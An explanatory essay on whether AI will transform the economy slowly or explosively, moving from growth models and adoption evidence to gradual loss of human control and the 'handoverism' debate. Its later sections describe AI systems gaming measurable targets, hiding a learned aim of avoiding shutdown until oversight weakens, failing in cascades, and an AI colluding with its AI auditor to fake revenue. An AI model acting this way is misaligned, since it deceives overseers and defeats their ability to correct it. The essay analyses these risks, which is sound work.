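Suppose a project takes 100 days, and 10 of them go to an inspection that nobody can shorten. If AI does the other 90 days of work a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 days and is about nine times as fast as before. If AI does that work in no time at all, the project still takes 10 days. In general, when a fraction f of a process cannot be sped up and the rest becomes k times faster, the whole becomes

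1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

times faster. The limit is tenfold when f is 10% and about 3.3-fold when f is 30%. The same arithmetic limits AI research while people still do part of it, but an economy has many more steps that could be slow.

Economists call such steps weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts the standard example, the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 after a rubber seal failed. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones applies the idea to computers. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers calculate very quickly, but a person still has to decide which calculations are worth doing. Someone in 1970 who knew how cheap computing would become might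 well have predicted mass unemployment, but American growth continued at about 2% a year.

The comparison with computers is limited because they never took over decision-making. An AI that could choose the calculation, interpret the answer and act on it would remove weak links that faster chips left in place. The argument for slow growth therefore depends on some essential work remaining beyond AI for a long time, and physical work is the obvious candidate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks, meaning that output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of these tasks done, or the value of one more unit of them, also grows without limit. If automating such a task takes too much computing power, people keep doing it even when capable AI is widespread.

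### Weak links in growth models

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put weak links into a model of the whole economy. In its simplest form, total output Y depends on the output Yᵢ of each task:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here σ is again the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output can never exceed the output of the scarcest task. Now suppose that machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

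(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| Work that becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 70% of GDP | 1.7 times | 3.3 times | 37 times |
| 90% of GDP | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

When σ is 0.5, the formula gives the same limits as the project with the inspection. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, AI that was infinitely productive in every job people can do remotely on a computer would make the economy less than a fifth larger.

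The 19% gain is surprisingly small, and it depends on two assumptions. One is the value of σ, since raising it to 0.75 increases the gain to about 240%. The other is that output from the remaining tasks stays the same. In reality, many of the office workers whom AI replaced would look for work in care, construction or other jobs that still needed people, and output there would rise. The formula is best read as the immediate effect, before anyone changes jobs.

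To forecast growth over time, Jones and Tonetti let machines take over more tasks each year. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, so an economy gains when it hands a task over. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, by their estimate, 87% of the growth in productivity since then would not have happened. Their model also has a feedback loop, in which automation produces more ideas and ideas produce more automation. They run it in two versions:

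| | AI continues past automation | The whole economy automates like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks |

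No real economy can have infinite income, so the last entry means only that growth keeps accelerating until the model stops being useful. The fast version also starts with growth at twice the usual American rate, so it describes an economy that AI has already changed.

Jones and Tonetti's slow version has three variants whose growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so growth statistics could not settle the argument in that time. In the first, machines eventually do everything and growth explodes. In the second, 3% of tasks always need people, and growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks. In the third, the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

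The historical estimates behind the model are also fragile. Jones and Tonetti estimated how much work machines had taken over since 1950 by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when each became automated. They call this a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people across the business sector falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

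Critics mostly accept that weak links exist and argue about how soon AI will remove them. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, which is higher than in the version above. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, because automation will happen earlier than Jones allows. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement to how seriously each camp takes bottlenecks. In one version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, output is only 4% higher by 2040, while AI researchers and company heads expect large effects within decades or even years.

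The usual weak-link forecast of slow growth therefore depends on AI automating work at the pace of earlier machines, an assumption that people who expect rapid change dispute.

### Explosive growth without a takeover

Some economists and forecasters think AI could raise growth about tenfold while institutions, markets and human control survive. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu review the case for such growth in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They argue mainly that people are the one input an economy cannot quickly manufacture. A firm that doubles its machines but not its staff gets less than twice the output. If AI and robots could do nearly all work, firms could spend their profits on more of these workers as well as more machines, and doubling both would double output. New ideas would raise output further.

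If machines do all the work, a textbook formula says that the growth rate equals the share of output that people invest, divided by the ratio of capital to yearly output, minus the share of capital that wears out each year. Jones and Tonetti's model uses 20% for investment, a ratio of 2.5 and depreciation of 5%, which would give growth of 3% (0.20/2.5 − 0.05). If AI workers and robots became so cheap that capital worth only half a year's output could do all the work, growth would be 35% (0.20/0.5 − 0.05), and output would double about every two years and four months. Growth would therefore depend mainly on how cheaply firms could make machine workers, and on whether a lack of land, energy, minerals or official permission would limit it first.

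Erdil and Besiroglu assess nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive economic growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They judge most of these unlikely to be decisive, and conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. They are least sure about how strictly governments would regulate AI, how tight the physical bottlenecks would be and how fast automation could proceed.

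This position belongs to neither of the usual camps, as Erdil's other views show. He doubts that better software alone could sustain an intelligence explosion, and expects explosive growth to come from deploying AI across the whole economy, with new data centres, power stations and factories. That process would be very fast by historical standards but highly visible. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, with growth of 15% a year, is broadly similar.

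None of these growth models includes a takeover, so the belief that people will stay in control needs some other basis. Narayanan and Kapoor, who do not expect explosive growth, base it on the difference between capability and power.

### What people have done with AI so far

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which gives people access to a capability, from diffusion, which requires them to use it in ways that change their work. By the first measure, AI has spread extraordinarily fast. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and any improvement to a chatbot can reach hundreds of millions of people at once. By the second, the evidence up to 2025 was much less impressive:

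- About 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. If it saved a quarter of the time in those hours, labour productivity would rise by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.
- Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day.
- In an American Medical Association survey, a majority of doctors used AI, but often for chores such as transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

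Radiology is a well-known reason to be cautious about predicting rapid job losses from AI. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. According to Narayanan's slides, forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, and does not attribute the expected growth to any identified skill at which radiologists beat AI. However, one occupation can't show what will happen in all the others, and radiologists have a legal monopoly that most office workers lack.

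The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. Williams describes AI in November as perhaps the fastest-growing industry in human history, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that customers barely use it. Programming has also changed faster than the gradual view would suggest, even if Anthropic's eightfold rise in code overstates the gain.

On the other side, Jones wrote in 2026 that American growth had been stable at about 2% a year for 150 years, and Moll and Imas expect growth to stay far below 10%. Fast-rising AI revenue with ordinary productivity growth also fits the history of electricity, since electric motors supplied half of factories' power before output per hour responded. But the same figures would appear early in explosive growth, so while they are strong evidence that AI hasn't yet transformed the economy, they are only weak evidence that it won't do so soon.

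People have forecast AI's effects less accurately than the technology itself. Daniel Kokotajlo conceded in a discussion that the predictions about social effects in his 2021 scenario had mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their own forecasts for this reason. They expect the world in 2027 to look much like it did in 2025, and decline to describe 2035 or 2045.

### Whether AI would face the same delays

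AI companies can use a new model in their own research long before the rest of the economy changes. They don't have to persuade customers, satisfy regulators or replace old factories first, so most of the delays in Narayanan and Kapoor's account hardly apply. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that researchers were nowhere close to AI that improves itself, but they admitted that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if anyone achieved it. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic a year later brings self-improving AI closer but does not amount to it.

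Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the limits on AI's effects lie outside the technology, so an AI cannot remove them by improving itself. This is convincing about hospitals, courts and power grids, but less so about danger, because an AI company could build a system far more capable than anything on sale while the economy looked much as it does now. They say that their arguments about the economy and about safety overlap very little, and that a reader can accept one set without the other.

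Another objection is that AI could do much of the work needed to adopt it. With electric motors, people had to redesign the factory, retrain the staff and persuade the owner to invest. An AI agent could write the software that connects it to a company's old systems, redraft procedures and teach employees how to use it, though in 2025 OpenAI was still sending human engineers to do this kind of work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI would spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to its progress.

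The bottleneck formula also applies to adoption. Suppose a technology would normally take 40 years to transform an industry, and 30 of those years go to design, programming, training and other work that AI could do a hundred times faster. The whole process would then take a little over ten years, nearly all of it spent on steps that more labour cannot speed up, such as winning public trust, settling who is liable for mistakes, passing laws and waiting for concrete to set. Adoption would be about four times as fast as electrification, but still gradual compared with a takeover in weeks.

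New companies could avoid some of those steps. Many of the gains from electricity came from new factories, and firms built around AI from the start might displace older ones that were still deciding how to use it. The new firms would need customers, capital and licences, which old firms already have, so their advantage would be greatest in lightly regulated work that people can do entirely on a computer.

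Narayanan and Kapoor accept that adopting AI feels different from adopting earlier technology. People who took up the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to it while computers became cheaper, connections improved and more websites appeared. With AI, a new capability reaches everyone at once, and people must constantly decide whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes diffusion slightly faster and makes it feel dramatically faster. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that gradual early effects do not show that AI is continuous with past technologies. That is correct, and the history of electricity also shows that a technology's early decades reveal little about its later ones.

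### Doubts about speed and doubts about direction

Williams's distinction between the speed and the direction of AI progress applies to all these doubts, many of which he shares. He defends what he calls responsible scepticism, which accepts that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle imitate anything in the human mind. He thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and economic change more gradual than enthusiasts predict. He knows of no decisive sceptical argument, so he thinks governments and the public should give real weight to the chance that the enthusiasts are right.

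Growth accelerates for at least the next 50 years in every variant of Jones and Tonetti's model, including the slow one that looks like a forecast of business as usual. In the central variant, growth eventually approaches 19% a year. Economists who use the model to argue against an imminent growth explosion are therefore mainly arguing about when rapid growth will arrive.

Williams's point does not cover every sceptic. If a few essential tasks must always be done by a person, growth in the same model eventually becomes slower than it is today, which is a different outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, so they can hardly agree that AI is heading towards it. And a dispute about speed can be the most important one in practice, because a government can retrain workers, rewrite its tax system and learn from mistakes in forty years, but may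 manage none of these in four.

Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its risks forward. AI has to strengthen almost every link in a chain to raise output greatly, while someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one. An AI that was superhuman at programming and mediocre at everything else would add little to GDP, by the calculation above, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

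## How control could be lost gradually, without a takeover

Slow adoption gives people more time to notice problems, but it does not guarantee that they stay in charge. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI disobeying an order, and that the loss could be permanent and might end in human extinction.

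### Why institutions serve people

Economies and governments serve most people fairly well, partly because people steer them on purpose by voting, striking or boycotting companies. Kulveit and colleagues think a more important reason is that institutions cannot function without people. In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A commuter can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and can afford it because an employer needs the commuter's work. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

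AI could remove the dependence in these steps:

1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at most work, including management.
2. Companies and governments that insist on human staff and human approval fall behind those that don't, so most of them switch.
3. People lose bargaining power as workers, and then as customers, because wages were their main income.
4. Institutions have less reason to serve people. Where they already reward harmful behaviour, such as selling addictive products, AI makes that behaviour more effective.
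5. Changes in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another.
6. People can no longer command enough resources to change course or, in the worst case, to survive.

Ordinary incentives are enough to cause each of these steps, even if no AI wants power. Current rules strengthen those incentives, because employers pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers but have few equivalent obligations for AI. Young people also have less reason to train for a job that AI may soon do, which leaves fewer people able to do it later.

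People might be richer than ever for much of this time. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live well on investments or government payments but make fewer and fewer of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs. Wages could rise at first and collapse only as automation neared completion, so a decade of good pay would not show that people were safe.

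The argument about culture is more speculative. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to spread them, and a belief that ruined its community usually disappeared with it. If AI systems write, recommend and respond to most of what people read, a harmful idea could spread without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models now reproduce the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people did much to spread it, so it is only weak evidence that culture could stop depending on people.

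### A state that no longer needs to tax wages

Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. This need also limited what governments could do, because officials and soldiers can refuse orders. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if its government relies on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. Such a government can often buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and it has less need to listen to anyone else.

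To see how AI could have a similar effect, suppose a country's government taxes all income at 30%, AI triples national output, and wages fall from 60% of output to 5%. The government then pays a basic income. The table leaves out people's income from shares.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| National output | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 15 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 90 |
| Share of tax revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 5% |
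| Tax revenue lost if wages fall by a fifth in a strike | 12% | 1% |
| Basic income payments | 0 | 45 |
| Citizens' income after tax | 42 | 55.5 |
| Share of that income that the government pays | 0% | 81% |

Citizens are about a third better off, and the government has more left to spend after paying them. But economic leverage has shifted from citizens to the government. A strike that would once have cost the government an eighth of its budget would now cost it almost nothing, and the government could cut most people's income by four-fifths.

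The change in incentives in this example need not lead to oppression. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy. It had strong institutions before it found the oil, as many countries will have when AI spreads. But Norway also still needed its citizens' work and taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that let governments restrain companies, and voters restrain governments, can also do harm. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence policy and public attitudes. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. A basic income protects people who lose their wages but makes them depend on the state. Regulating AI-made media to protect culture gives the state more power over what citizens read. Giving citizens more direct control over the state lets manipulated opinion do more damage. These are real drawbacks, but they do not show that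 every remedy would fail. Courts, independent broadcasters and pension funds already give people some protection from whoever funds those institutions.

### Small harms that end in a collapse

Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe institutions that keep functioning but no longer serve people. AI could also damage institutions until they stop functioning. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, which means extinction or an unrecoverable loss of humanity's potential. Kasirzadeh calls a risk decisive if one abrupt, large-scale event would cause the catastrophe, as in a takeover by a superintelligence. A risk is accumulative if many smaller harms weaken society over time, until an event that society could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

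The smaller harms are familiar, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses, and they can make one another worse. For example, forged videos might lead people to distrust all news. If a cyberattack then hit a bank, they might ignore official reassurance and rush to withdraw their money.

Suppose a country's banks can survive any panic in which people withdraw up to 10% of deposits, and larger panics happen about once a century. The chance of a collapse within ten years is about 10%. If years of fraud and distrust reduce that limit to 3%, and panics larger than that happen about every five years, the chance rises to about 89%. The panic that ruined the banks might be an ordinary one, and anyone who studied only that panic would miss most of the cause, which was the years of fraud and distrust before it.

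But a banking collapse is far from an existential catastrophe. Countries have recovered from hyperinflation, civil war and defeat, often with help from abroad. The accumulative route requires failures that spread across the world and prevent recovery, and Kasirzadeh does not say where the critical thresholds lie. Her distinction is most useful in the dispute between people who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction. In 2023 Hinton said that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, were not "existentially serious" in the way his own were. If harms can accumulate as Kasirzadeh describes, reducing present harms also makes a catastrophe less likely.

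### When a slow loss of control ends suddenly

Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes a slow loss of control and a possible abrupt ending. In the slow part, companies and governments cannot directly measure what they want, so they train AI systems to improve things they can measure. A police force might train them to reduce reported crimes, a ministry to raise reported life satisfaction, and an investment fund to increase wealth on paper.

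Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 600 of them. An AI that prevented 200 burglaries would reduce reports to about 480. If it instead made reporting so tedious that only 30% of victims did it, reports would fall to 300. The second approach reduces reports more, even though it prevents no burglaries. Officials can correct a crude trick like this. But as AI becomes more capable and supplies more of the information they rely on, officials find it harder to tell whether the city is safer or only the statistics have improved. People lose influence gradually, with no particular day on which the loss becomes irreversible.

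In the abrupt part, some AI systems have learned an aim such as avoiding shutdown, because it helped them do well in training. They cooperate while people can still correct them, for the same reason as in a treacherous turn, and companies give them more and more to run. None of them could overpower humanity in normal times, but then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack weakens human oversight, and automated systems fail in quick succession.

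The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 model of riots shows that a small change in one member of a group can change what the whole group does. Suppose 100 AI systems run a country's infrastructure. One will stop obeying people whatever the others do, another will stop once one has, another once two have, and so on up to the last, which will stop once 99 have. All 100 will then stop obeying. But if the system that would have stopped after one other needs two instead, only the first will stop. Inspectors who tested each system separately would get almost the same results in both cases. Real systems would not have such evenly spaced thresholds, and independent safeguards could stop the spread, but a long period without trouble would be poor evidence that a chain of failures could not start.

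### Warning and correction in slow and fast scenarios

Slow scenarios rely more on human mistakes than fast ones do. The table compares a sudden takeover by one AI with both parts of Christiano's essay and with the "production web", a scenario by the researcher Andrew Critch. In Critch's scenario, AI-run businesses trade with one another and maximise output regardless of human needs.

| Scenario | Human decisions that matter | Pressure to keep using AI | What AI must be able to do | Can people fix faults as they appear? |
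|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI suddenly seizes power | Building it, and perhaps releasing it | Matters little after release | Overpower the world from almost nothing | No time |
| Slow drift towards bad measures | Automating widely and responding poorly to warning signs | Fairly strong | Nothing special, because people hand over control | Partly |
| Production web | The same, and shrugging off small disasters | Very strong | Overpower people from a strong position in the economy | Less well |
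| Drift followed by cascading failures | The same, as the disasters get worse | Strong | Overpower people after a crisis has weakened them | Badly |

A sudden takeover would require an extraordinarily capable AI, but hardly any assumptions about how people would respond, because they would have no time to. People could lose control gradually to much weaker AI, but only if they kept using a dangerous technology for years while the evidence against it grew. The usual explanations for why they would do so are profit, rivalry between countries and the benefits to ordinary users. If those pressures were weaker and people made better decisions, the AI would have to be more capable and harder to correct for people to lose control.

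Slow change is safer in one important way, because it leaves time for more reviews. A takeover within a year leaves time for only one annual review. If each review has a 15% chance of exposing a fundamental fault, ten reviews have about an 80% chance of exposing it at least once (1 − 0.85¹⁰).

The 80% figure holds only if each review is as good as the last. Suppose a factory's AI colludes with its AI auditor to report revenue that doesn't exist. The owner might tighten the audit without asking why the two systems cheated, and the next deception would have to be subtler to succeed. Every year without a disaster also makes warnings sound more alarmist and leaves people less able to manage without AI.

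Gradual change also offers no obvious moment to stop. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, because the risk would arise on a definite day. Companies that let AI choose their suppliers would do so one at a time, so nobody would face a similar decision about whether the overall change should go ahead.

### Handing over control on purpose

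People might also give up control deliberately. In October 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, published an essay defending this idea. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that Alexander distinguishes successionism, the view that AI should rule the Earth even at humanity's expense, from handoverism, the view that people may serve their own interests best by putting trustworthy AI in charge. He finds handoverism plausible. In the version he seems to prefer, people first become convinced that a godlike AI shares their values and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

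In November, the writer Ruxandra Teslo attacked the idea of permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recalls an engineer at a leading AI company who told her he didn't want this outcome but saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and was more afraid that everyone would die. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, what democracy would mean under it, and when most of humanity would get to consent. EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) reports two further objections, that people who had given up oversight could not check whether the AI still served them, and that later generations would lose the chance to choose for themselves.

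Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the AI companies holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among those in core roles inside the companies. She based this on conversations, not a survey, and had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks. Her estimate also seems to combine people who welcome a handover with people who are merely resigned to it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in an October lecture that people in the industry expect a handover because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He later published the lecture as his personal view in *The Silent Consensus* (2026).

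On 25 November the dispute reached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic staff think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers. Amodei had said that AI should take over "life-critical" decisions, but that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

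Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a post quoted by Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) is not convinced by this denial, given Amodei's earlier writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

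People in this debate often confuse delegating tasks with giving up authority. A passenger in a self-driving car delegates the driving but still chooses the destination and can sell the car. People also agree that fewer crashes are better, so statistics can show whether the car drives well, but no comparable measure could show that an AI had chosen the right future for humanity. The comparison therefore supports delegating more tasks to AI, but not letting it choose that future.

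Delegating work to AI can make authority hard to recover. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that, according to Anthropic, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September. Anthropic's managers can still overrule Claude, but they would lose a great deal by doing without it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that AI's ability to improve itself may need limits.

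OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, also argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. OpenAI's reason is that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control that way, and asks its rivals to commit to the same.

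Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, answers that the companies reject handover without a stable alternative. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes using AI to monitor other AI, so that trustworthy systems stay ahead of dangerous ones. Mowshowitz replies that even this would need a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce. The only alternative Mowshowitz considers no worse is not building superintelligence at all. He is right that rejecting a handover is not a plan for avoiding one. OpenAI's limits would be the start of a plan only if its competitors agreed to them and somebody could measure how far a system surpassed people.

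### Whether owners, voters or loyal AI could prevent it

People own the AI systems, and shareholders and voters can replace those who run companies and governments. This is a strong objection to the idea that humanity would lose control, as long as the law is upheld. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI would do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise it properly. The greater difficulty may be that a company that brought back human approval would lose business to competitors that hadn't. A law could bind them all, as laws against child labour do, but a government might hesitate to pass one if it feared falling behind a rival country. The objection therefore works if people can agree on common rules, within countries and sometimes between them.

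Ownership also protects only the owners. If a few thousand people owned most AI systems and everyone else lived on government payments, most people would not be in control, even though some humans still were.

AI systems that are loyal to people could also help, by explaining new laws, exposing manipulation and negotiating for citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that loyalty to the owner is not enough. Two rival supermarkets might each have a perfectly loyal AI that recommends replacing the staff, and each AI could be right about its own company's interests, even though workers across all such companies are also their customers. An AI that served citizens in general could look for an agreement that left everyone better off, so loyal AI is a stronger objection to the gradual loss of control if people build such systems and listen to them. But an AI with enough authority to overrule companies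 and governments for people's benefit would hold most of the power itself, and Teslo's questions about consent and oversight would apply to it.

### What earlier automation suggests

Machines have replaced human labour for more than two centuries, and in that time ordinary people gained political power in many countries. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work that employers needed. If governments extended rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers, this history fits Kulveit and colleagues' theory as well as it fits the optimistic one.

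Pensioners are a better test, because most of them have stopped working. They receive large payments from the state, yet politicians compete for their support. This suggests that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. The example is not decisive, because pensioners earned many of their rights while they were working. They also live in societies that still depend on their children's work, and no country has yet tried to remain a democracy when hardly anyone's labour matters.

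A critic could also object that the theory is hard to disprove. If wages collapse, the theory looks right, and if people prosper, its defenders can say that prosperity is hiding their loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that would help, such as AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. These figures would show how much people had delegated to AI, but not whether they could still take back control.

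A better test would be what happens when people try to reverse a decision. The theory would look weaker if labour's share of income fell sharply, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, but voters could still raise taxes on AI companies, ban an automated system they disliked and remove the officials who had bought it. It would look stronger if such attempts failed more often in the countries and industries that had automated most, especially where the economy was doing well.
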